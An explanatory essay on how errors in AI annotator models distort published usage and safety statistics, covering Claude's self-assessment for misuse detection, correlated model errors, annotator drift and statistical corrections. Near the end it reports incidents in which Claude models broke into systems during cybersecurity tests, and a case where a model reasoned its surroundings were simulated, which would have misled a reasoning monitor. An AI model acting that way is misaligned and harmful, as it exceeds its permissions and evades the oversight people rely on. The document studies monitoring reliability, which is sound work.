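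A correlation of 0.71 means that differences in one measure account for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The correlation compares clusters, and agreement on individual conversations could be much lower. Suppose there are two clusters of 100 conversations each. In the first, the classifiers flag 10 conversations and the model gives high scores to 10 others. In the second, the classifiers flag 30 and the model gives high scores to 30 others. The two measures would be perfectly correlated across the clusters, even though they never picked out the same conversation.

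As described earlier, Anthropic looked for the classifiers' mistakes in clusters where the two measures disagreed. In a cluster titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes", which had a high concern score, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. In another, about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60%. These figures show where the classifiers could be missing many violations, but they don't measure recall, because some of the unflagged conversations may have been within the rules.

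Researchers sometimes check a model's labels against a mix of human and model labels, which can make the check look more independent than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) used a Llama model to sort other models' replies into categories. An AI assistant labelled all 60 replies in the main check and the author labelled 20 of them, so the other 40 were checked only against another model's labels. The classifier agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time, but only on replies that took a clear position. When a reply was based on a misunderstanding of the question, the classifier still assigned it to one of the available answers. Reporting agreement with the person separately would make a result like this easier to interpret.

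### Anthropic's self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the system still has the processed conversation in memory and Claude writes only a short answer.

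On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, but they measure agreement with the classifier. The share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches also depends on what the classifier misses.

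Suppose that traffic contains 1,000 harmful conversations, and that the classifier catches 800 of them and flags nothing harmless (invented figures). Self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, or 624. If it also misses all 200 that the classifier missed, its true recall is 624 in 1,000, or about 62%. In general:

true recall = r × s + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the recall of the reference, s is the share of the reference's catches that the annotator also flags, and u is the share of the reference's misses that the annotator flags. With r at 80% and s at 78%:

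| Share of the classifier's misses that self-assessment catches (u) | True recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 67.4% |
| 50% | 72.4% |
| 78% | 78.0% |

The published 78% is the true recall only if self-assessment works as well on the conversations the classifier missed as on the ones it caught. That seems unlikely, because the missed ones are probably harder. By the same calculation, the 94% for high-priority cases could mean a true recall of about 75%, although a strong classifier presumably misses fewer severe cases than mild ones.

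Anthropic's training method gives some reason to expect that the system and the model it learned from will miss the same things. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments Claude learned from, and later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. The article warns that Claude will therefore miss whatever the stronger model fails to recognize. If the classifier in the test was that model or a close relative, Claude's agreement with it can't reveal these gaps.

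The best evidence against a complete overlap is Zhang and colleagues' report that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The examples in 凤凰网 include more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Another example is a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate romance and investment scams.

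The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Claude still caught over 80% of the fraud, so it evidently does more than memorize the teacher's examples.

It is harder to say how much these discoveries raise u. Other methods may have classified the same conversations as harmless, which would show that self-assessment can detect harm that they can't. Or nobody may have run a strong classifier on those conversations. According to the article, a separate safety model uses up to nearly a quarter of the system's computing power, while self-assessment uses under 2%. A method that needs little computing power and is run on far more traffic will find new abuse even if it is no better at recognizing it.

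Anthropic could estimate how much the classifier misses by having people read some of the apparent false positives. When self-assessment flags a conversation that the classifier passed, the test counts the flag as an error, but the classifier may be wrong. At a 1% false positive rate, a million conversations that the classifier passed would produce about 10,000 such flags. If reviewers read a random 200 of them and found ten harmful, the classifier would have missed about 500 harmful conversations that self-assessment caught. This check wouldn't find the harmful conversations that both missed, which would be among the other 990,000.

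### How often different models make the same mistakes

A company can reduce shared blind spots somewhat by taking its reference from a different developer's model, but this helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, with mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

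Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for the company. A strong reference makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, but if the annotator is also strong, the two will probably share more of the mistakes that remain.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. Less accurate models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. This effect was larger for models from the same company as the reference model. Models more accurate than the reference model scored too low, because they were marked wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly. If a company uses an older model to check a better annotator, the check could therefore count some of the annotator's correct labels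 as errors.

More recent measurements vary a good deal by task:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.
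- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, whereas the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found more moderate overlap on everyday calculations. The answer patterns of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had a correlation of 0.65, the highest among five models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations with most of the others were about 0.38 to 0.54.

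The forecasting result may exaggerate the problem somewhat. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters err in the same direction, and the human figure comes from other research rather than the same 568 questions. Still, a correlation that high leaves little benefit in asking several models. If n models have equally large errors and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging this many independent models:

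effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three models and the average correlation of 0.77, this is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1.3 (1 / 0.77). Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would give 2.1.

None of these studies measured labels for conversations. The closest evidence is what earlier sections described: the two models that mislabelled the same nine reports as assassinations, and the 19 that all judged African American English angrier. The measure that Kim and colleagues used wouldn't work for a yes-or-no label such as "harmful", because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. What matters there is how often both models are wrong about the same conversation, which a team can calculate from a sample that people have labelled:

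share where both are wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates and d is the share of conversations on which they disagree. Suppose the annotator and the reference are each wrong about 10% of the sample. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of conversations and both be wrong on only 1%. If they disagree on just 4%, both are wrong on 8%, so comparing them misses four fifths of the annotator's mistakes. A team that looked only at the models' 96% agreement would overestimate the annotator's accuracy, which is 90%.

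## What happens to the figures when the annotator model is updated

Even a thorough test covers only one version of an annotator with one prompt. Companies replace their models every few months, and the new model can label the same conversations differently. This annotator drift is most misleading in trends, because a reader who sees a category grow from one report to the next will naturally assume that users have changed.

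### Four reasons a trend line can move

Anthropic publishes comparisons over time in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the January 2026 edition, for example, Anthropic compared usage in August and November 2025. A difference between two dates can have at least four causes. Suppose the share of conversations labelled "emotional support" goes up:

| What changed | Possible explanation | How to check |
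|---|---|---|
| The users | More people turn to the chatbot when they feel low | Label both months with the same annotator and prompt, and see whether the rise remains |
| The observed model | A new chatbot asks people how they feel, and they answer | Compare users of the old and new chatbots in the same month |
| The annotator | A new annotator treats complaints about work as distress | Have both annotators label the same conversations |
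| The prompt or categories | Analysts widen the definition to include loneliness | Apply both definitions with the same annotator |

The timing of a change in the figures can help show whether it came from users or from the annotator. Users' behaviour often follows the calendar. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that tax-related requests were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, stayed about as high the next day, and then dropped sharply. When a company switches annotators, the figure jumps on the day of the switch and stays at its new level, but a new chatbot can produce the same kind of jump.

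Analysts can check whether the model being observed explains a difference by comparing conversations that used the same model. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, where a classifier rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale than in ordinary chats. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models much more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations with Sonnet, a mid-sized Claude model. The choice of model therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

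A change in sampling can also change the figures. Earlier editions of the Index used seven-day samples, while the June edition samples some conversations every day. A seven-day sample from mid-April would contain far more tax questions than one from May, even with the same annotator and definitions.

### A jump with no change in users

Suppose that 5% of conversations belong in a category, month after month. The old annotator has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the new one has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The reported share is:

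reported share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

old annotator: 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 4.45%

new annotator: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

In a sample of 100,000 conversations, updating the annotator raises the number of flags from 4,450 to 6,400, an increase of 44%, even though users' behavior has not changed. Of the 1,950 extra flags, 1,000 are real cases that the old annotator missed and 950 are new false alarms.

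The new annotator is better by most standards. It misses 500 real cases instead of 1,500, and its kappa with the correct labels rises from 0.73 to 0.78. But its percentage is further from the truth, because the old annotator's 950 false alarms offset most of its 1,500 misses. Even switching to a perfect annotator would create a false trend. The reported rate would go from 4.45% one month to 5% the next, which would look like a 12% rise even though the true rate had stayed at 5%.

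Switching annotators can also hide a real change. If the true prevalence had fallen from 5% to 2.8% in the same month, the new annotator would have reported about 4.5%, so the measured rate would have stayed flat.

There is therefore a good case for keeping a flawed annotator to measure trends. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. With percentages, the biases cancel only partly. The old annotator would show a true rise of one percentage point as 0.69 points (0.70 − 0.01), which is in the right direction but too small.

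### When the annotator and the observed model change together

Anthropic uses Claude models to read conversations with Claude, so a single release can change both the model being observed and the annotator. When each model assesses its own conversations, both change at every release.

Suppose a company launches a new chatbot and moves its monitoring pipeline to the same model that week. The share of conversations labelled harmful then falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. The new chatbot may have discouraged harmful requests, the new annotator may be more lenient, or it may refuse more often to label the worst conversations, and the trend alone can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

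Updating the annotator when a new chatbot launches makes the figures harder to compare just when a company most needs a reliable comparison. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic uses Clio to look for unexpected risks during periods such as launches of new capabilities. Keeping the old annotator for a month or two after a launch would separate the two changes. But the old annotator may make different mistakes on the new chatbot's conversations, for instance if those conversations are longer or involve unfamiliar tasks, so people would still need to check a fresh sample.

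### How much versions of a model differ

Differences between models of the same family can be large. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had models continue a conversation by writing the user's next message. An annotator then decided whether each message was a genuine reaction to the chatbot's answer. The researchers compared three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with AI researchers who labelled 100 difficult examples without seeing the models' labels:

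| Annotator | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 67% | 0.255 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 0.688 |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 77% | 0.481 |

The largest model was not the best, but the choice of examples probably put it at a disadvantage. The researchers built the set partly from cases where nano and the largest model disagreed. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, while mini could be right in all of these cases. On a more typical set of examples, where the paper compares only mini and nano, mini again did much better (0.766 against 0.354).

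Shekkizhar and colleagues first labelled 7,815 messages with nano. When they relabelled them with mini, the share of genuine reactions fell from 26.6% to 18.5%. The change varied widely between the observed models. On a set of health conversations, the share for gpt-oss-120b dropped from 21.2% to 4.8%, while the shares for the Qwen models stayed about the same or rose slightly. On another set, gpt-oss-120b had ranked first under nano, and the researchers warn against relying on that result. A new annotator can therefore change comparisons between groups as well as the overall level.

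Updating a model can shift its scores in either direction. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average mark changed in every pair, by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average was 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's, and Sonnet 4.6's was 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Yet the correlation with human marks was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so a tester who looked only at correlation would have seen a slight improvement.

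An update can also make a score useless without any visible fault. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models that rated research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and the program that collected the scores detected no errors. On reviews of code, the same version could still tell good work from bad. If this happened to a concern score, the pipeline would keep producing numbers, but analysts could no longer use them to find worrying conversations.

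Updating the annotator model breaks the company's series of figures and may not improve the labels. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers, and found no statistically reliable gain in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax's models. All this evidence comes from tasks that involve judgement, and more clear-cut labels should change much less.

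### Silent updates and retired models

A company that runs its own models at least knows when it replaces them. Outside researchers usually pay to use a model on its developer's servers, and the developer can change it without telling them.

The best-known early demonstration is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The researchers asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime, but the June version of GPT-4 answered "no" to nearly all of them. Someone using GPT-4 to track the share of primes would have seen it fall to almost zero, even though the list had not changed. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and a similar change in an annotator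 could mean more refusals.

Those models are long out of date, but models still change without notice. *OLAF* (2025), a paper on using models to label data in software research, lists updates that change a model's behaviour but not its name among the sources of unreliable results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

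Researchers can avoid silent updates by requesting a dated version, but only until the developer withdraws it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts. In 42% of them, the developer had withdrawn the model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years. One of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the clusters in the original version of Clio. Anthropic retired it in October 2025, so outsiders can no longer repeat that step with the same model, though Anthropic presumably can. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay study.

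Once a model is no longer available, other researchers can't check its labels by rerunning it, as *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) points out. They can still test whether a different model leads to the same conclusion. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls this robustness, and reserves "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model. Robustness is arguably more important to a reader of usage statistics, because a biased annotator will make the same mistakes when it is rerun.

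Open-weight models avoid both problems because anyone can download and keep them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* suggests considering them when a project needs strong reproducibility. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) records the exact revision of each open model so that others can download the same files.

### How to change annotators without losing the trend

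A company can protect a trend in five steps:

1. Fix the annotator's exact version, prompt and settings, and record them with every set of results.
2. Keep a frozen test set of conversations with human labels, and rerun the annotator on it regularly and before any switch.
3. Have the old and new annotators label the same traffic for several weeks.
4. Relabel older conversations with the new annotator, as far back as the company still has them.
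5. Publish the date of the switch and mark a break in the series.

The conversations and human labels in the frozen test set never change, so if the results move by more than ordinary variation between runs, the annotator or its prompt must have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a monitoring program based on this idea by switching the annotator from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The program correctly attributed the change to the annotator in all 60 runs.

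Li also tried the common alternative of repeating an ordinary significance test every time a new result arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to be wrong. A company should test on a few dates fixed in advance, or use a statistical method designed for continuous checking.

The test set needs enough conversations that deserve the label and enough that don't. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. Yes-or-no labels carry less information than marks out of 1,000. In the worked example, with 100 conversations that deserve the label and 2,000 that don't, switching from the old annotator to the new one would raise correct flags from about 70 to about 90 and false alarms from about 20 to about 40, which is enough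 to see both changes.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a sample log in which kappa with human labels starts at 0.61. It falls to 0.58 after a model update, which counts as a pass, and to 0.53 after a later technical change, which triggers a warning. But kappa alone would not have revealed the problem in the worked example, where it improved while the reported share rose by 44%. The company's log should also include recall, the false-positive rate and the share of conversations flagged.

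A frozen set of conversations can reveal a shift without showing how large it is on real traffic. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the scores became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on a hand-picked test set and by 0.73 on a larger collection. A frozen set also becomes outdated as people find new uses for chatbots, so the company should add recent conversations to it and report results on the original ones separately.

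The overlap period measures the shift directly. In the worked example, 100,000 conversations from one month might give this result:

| | New annotator flags | New annotator doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old annotator flags | 3,700 | 750 | 4,450 |
| Old annotator doesn't flag | 2,700 | 92,850 | 95,550 |
| Total | 6,400 | 93,600 | 100,000 |

The two annotators' totals differ by 1,950, but they disagree on 3,450 conversations. Reviewers could read a random sample of those 3,450 to see which annotator is usually right. Running both annotators on 10,000 conversations would be enough to measure the jump of 1.95 percentage points to within about 0.4 points. This adds little cost because annotator models are cheap to run.

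Multiplying all the old figures by 1.44 (6.4 / 4.45) is not a substitute for relabelling, because that ratio holds only when the true prevalence is 5%. In an earlier month with a true prevalence of 1%, the old annotator would have reported about 1.7% and the new one 2.9%, a ratio of 1.7. No formula can recover the individual labels either. Zhang and Yang found that a simple conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores moved.

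A company can relabel only the conversations it still has. Companies delete old conversations to protect privacy, and users delete some themselves, so the ones that remain may not be typical of the month they came from. If just the summaries are left, the company can only cluster them again.

Where relabelling isn't possible, the company should chart the old and new annotators' figures as separate lines and show both for the overlap period. Readers can then see that the jump from 4.5% to 6.4% came from the change of annotator. If the chart joins the two lines, many readers will think the jump reflects a change among users.

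### Category definitions drift too

People also change their minds about what a category means. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied developers who were writing criteria for judging a model's output. The developers kept revising their criteria because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The researchers call this criteria drift and compare it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they notice common errors.

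An analyst might read 100 conversations labelled "emotional reliance", find that many users had only thanked the chatbot warmly, and exclude thanks from the definition. The new definition is better, but next month's share of conversations with that label will be lower even if users behave the same way. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed similar revisions and asks how much they reflect a real change in people's criteria rather than a reaction to the particular outputs they saw.

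Small revisions matter most for rare categories. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a looser definition wrongly included one more message in every 10,000, that figure would double. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and user population change, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

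Definitions and annotators often change together. Shankar and colleagues note that a new model can itself cause criteria drift, because its outputs give people different things to react to. To separate the effects, a company can run every combination on the same conversations, as in this invented example:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old annotator | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| New annotator | 6.4% | 4.6% |

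The new annotator raised the figure by 1.9 points under the old definition, and the new definition then lowered it by 1.8. A report that gave only the figures before and after both changes, 4.5% and 4.6%, would make the series look stable.

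## What the errors do to published percentages

A published percentage is usually the share of conversations an annotator flagged, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. A company that knows how often its annotator makes each mistake can estimate the true share from the reported one.

### Working back to the true share

Call the true share p, the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the reported share q. The formula for the reported share from the previous section is then:

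q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Multiplying out the last term and collecting the parts that contain p gives:

q = f + p × (r − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by (r − f) then gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction recovers the right answer for both annotators in the earlier example, where the reported share jumped from 4.45% to 6.4% although users hadn't changed:

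old annotator: (0.0445 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 5%

new annotator: (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 5%

Many studies report precision instead of the false-positive rate. Of the share q that the annotator flags, a fraction equal to the precision is correct, and those correct flags are a fraction r of all the conversations that deserve the label. So:

p = q × precision / recall

In the donated ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share labelled Expressing grew to roughly a fifth of conversations. The label had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.78, mainly because users who shared their feelings were usually asking for something too. The corrected share is less than half the reported one:

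0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9%

This assumes that the error rates from the 194 hand-labelled conversations carry over to the conversations behind the 20%. That sample is small, and the published rates imply that the model gave the label to at most about 40 of its conversations, 14 of them correctly. The precision could be anywhere from 22% to 50%, so the corrected share could be between about 6% and 13%.

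Precision also changes with how common a category is, so it carries over less well than the false-positive rate does. The hand-labelled conversations were a random draw from the whole collection, while the 20% describes the end of a period in which the share rose from a few percent. Suppose the model had flagged only 10% of the hand-labelled conversations (an invented figure). Its false-positive rate would then be about 7%, and if that rate had stayed the same, the correction would give:

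(0.20 − 0.07) / (0.78 − 0.07) = 18%

If people began giving more background before asking a question, the false-positive rate probably rose too. The true share is probably below 20%, but it is hard to tell whether it is closer to 9% or 18%.

The correction is least reliable for poor annotators. If recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 30%, then r − f is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share. The formula can even give a negative share, for example when an annotator with a measured false-positive rate of 3% flags only 2% of real traffic. The annotator's false-positive rate must then be lower on real traffic than it was in the test.

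### Five conversations in 250,000

False alarms matter most for rare categories. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), these were a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September. If the published shares are plain fractions of that sample, they correspond to these numbers:

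| Category | Reported share | Conversations | False-positive rate that would produce the whole figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 1 in 17 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 1 in 196 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Violating Anthropic's election policies | 0.002% | 5 | 1 in 50,000 |

An annotator that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000 would produce all five violations through false alarms alone. By the 3/n rule of thumb, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations and find no false alarms to rule out that error rate.

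A false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000 is less remarkable than it sounds, because most conversations, such as a request for a soup recipe, are hard to mistake for election fraud. Nearly all the false alarms would presumably come from the 1,275 conversations about elections. Five mistakes among those is a rate of 1 in 255, which is quite plausible for a label that takes judgement. This also suggests a much smaller test, in which reviewers read several hundred harmless election conversations instead of 150,000 conversations of every kind.

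It also means that the overall false-positive rate will rise when more people talk about elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If the annotator still wrongly flagged one in 255 election conversations, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 49 false alarms. The reported rate of violations would rise from 0.002% to 0.02% even if there were no real violations.

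The growth in election conversations is much more certain. Even if every conversation in September's 0.51% had been a false positive, the same false-positive rate on Election Day would account for only about half a percentage point of the 5%.

The reported share also doesn't account for violations the annotator missed. If all five flags were correct and the annotator had a recall of 50%, the sample would contain about ten violations. Violations would make up 0.1% of the sample, or 250 conversations, only if the annotator had missed 98% of them. Anthropic's conclusion that violations were rare among these users therefore seems safe, but the exact figure seems unreliable. Chance could produce five cases when the expected number was anything from about 2 to 12, so a later figure of 0.004% would be poor evidence that violations had doubled.

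EconoTimes adds that the 0.01% for voting advice is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, it is consistent with about one flagged conversation, not five. An upper end is a reasonable figure to publish for something rare, but readers will probably mistake it for the measured share. A standard confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling error, so it would not account for an annotator that missed half the violations.

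The percentages also depend on which conversations are included. The election figures describe Anthropic's consumer app, but a group that wanted to generate thousands of fake political posts might well use the API, which lets a program send requests to Claude directly. Anthropic also left out API customers and business accounts in its pilot with outside researchers.

### What it means to find nothing

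Companies sometimes report that they looked for a behaviour and found no cases. Suppose an annotator flags nothing in n conversations. Each conversation has a chance p × r of deserving the label and getting it, so the chance of no hits at all is:

(1 − p × r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × r)

This chance falls to 5% when n × p × r is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the true share is therefore:

p ≤ 3 / (n × r)

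If an annotator finds no hits in 250,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 83,000 if the annotator is perfect and about 1 in 17,000 if its recall is 20%. The second limit is the same as for a perfect annotator that processed only 50,000 conversations.

Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts was a search of this kind. Anthropic reports that, besides the four break-ins already known, the scan found no incidents of similar or worse severity. For a different kind of serious incident that the scan never found, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 160 million if recall was perfect and about 1 in 80 million if recall was 50%.

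In many of the transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so those limits are less reassuring than they look. The collection included training runs, logs from subagents (copies of a model that handle parts of a task) and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. If an incident could happen only in those, n is 9.2 million, and with a recall of 50% the limit is about 1 in 1.5 million. All four known incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, which are probably a much smaller group still.

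The formula treats the transcripts as a sample and puts an upper limit on how often incidents would happen in similar ones. For the transcripts that Anthropic actually scanned, the plausible number of undiscovered incidents depends only on recall. If the scan catches half of all incidents, it would miss all of five further incidents only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so there are unlikely to be more than four. If it catches only a tenth, it could plausibly have missed as many as 28. Recall here combines the first pass and Claude's review, so if each catches 80% of the incidents that reach it, the whole scan catches 64%.

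These calculations also assume that the scan misses incidents independently, but some kinds may mislead the annotator every time. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The big scan did catch that incident. But if another kind of incident reliably misleads the annotator, recall for that kind is near zero, and 3/(n × r) gives no useful upper limit however many transcripts the company scans.

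The limit doesn't apply to transcripts that weren't searched either. Anthropic's first, smaller scan left out the transcripts containing the fourth incident, so no calculation based on that scan could have revealed it.

Large denominators are also easy to misread. Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began scanning the 481 million transcripts, although Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, writes that finding them required scanning all 481 million. Four in 481 million is not a useful incident rate either, because the total includes a huge number of transcripts where a break-in was not possible.

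### Correcting the figure with a human-labelled sample

A company can avoid borrowing error rates from another set of conversations if people may read a small random sample of the ones it is counting. The method has four steps:

1. The annotator labels all the conversations, and the team records the share it flags.
2. The team draws a random sample of the same conversations, and people label them without seeing the annotator's answers.
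3. For each sampled conversation, the team subtracts the annotator's label from the human one, with yes as 1 and no as 0. A false alarm gives −1, a missed case gives +1, and agreement gives 0.
4. The team averages these differences and adds the result to the share from the first step.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose an annotator labels 33% of 250,000 conversations as work. People read 1,000 of them and find 50 false alarms and 20 missed cases:

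average difference: (20 − 50) / 1,000 = −3 percentage points

corrected share: 33% − 3 points = 30%

The margin of error is about 1.6 points either way. If the team used only the human labels, its estimate would depend more on which conversations were sampled. Suppose the 1,000 conversations happened to include slightly too many about work, so that the annotator flagged 34.5% of them. After removing the false alarms and adding the missed cases, the share based on human labels would be 31.5%, with a margin of 2.9 points. The combined method largely avoids this problem because it uses the sample only to measure how the annotator's labels differ from the human ones, and gets the overall level from all 250,000 conversations. To reach a margin of 1.6 points with human labels alone, people would have to read about 3,000 conversations.

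The method helps much less when the annotator is poor. With the error rates for Expressing, a sample of 1,000 might contain 130 false alarms and 20 missed cases. The correction of −11 points would lower a reported 20% to 9%, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The human labels alone would also give 9%, but with a margin of 1.8 points, so adding the annotator's labels makes the estimate less precise.

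Improved versions of the method avoid this by giving the annotator's labels less weight when they are unreliable. If the machine-labelled set is very large, n human labels are then worth about this many:

n / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the annotator's. At a correlation of 0.9, combining 1,000 human labels with the annotator's labels gives an estimate as precise as about 5,300 human labels alone would. The equivalent is 1,330 at a correlation of 0.5 and only 1,100 at 0.3. For a label like task completion, where the model's labels barely agreed with people's, a company might as well rely on the human readers.

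Rare categories are also difficult, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly contain no cases of a category with a prevalence of 0.002%. Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, lets the team give some conversations a higher chance of being selected for reading, as long as it knows each one's chance. The team then divides each difference by that chance, so a difference found in a conversation with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

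In the election analysis, for example, people could read all five flagged conversations, half of the others about elections, and one in 500 of the rest. Reading these roughly 1,100 conversations would reveal false alarms and many of the missed cases that are openly about elections. But if the readers found one missed violation among the rest, it would count as 500, and the estimate would rise from 0.002% to about 0.2%. If they found none, they still couldn't rule out several hundred missed violations. The method avoids systematic error on average, but it can't give a precise figure for something so rare.

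Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce any mistake the readers make consistently. And the sample has to come from the conversations the company is counting, so human labels on WildChat can't reliably correct a percentage for Claude.ai.

### When the choice of annotator decides the result

Analysts often care less about an exact percentage than about whether two groups differ. *Large Language Model Hacking* examined how much the choice of model and prompt can change the answer to that question. A study can find a difference that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or get the direction of a real one wrong.

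*Large Language Model Hacking* reports that at least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of the cases it covers, or 66.5% with only the top models. At least one combination led to the right conclusion in 98.9% of cases with all the models and 95.1% with the top ones. The two figures for the top models add up to 161.6%, so in at least 61.6% of cases, one reasonable-looking choice of model and prompt led to the right conclusion and another led to a wrong one from the same texts.

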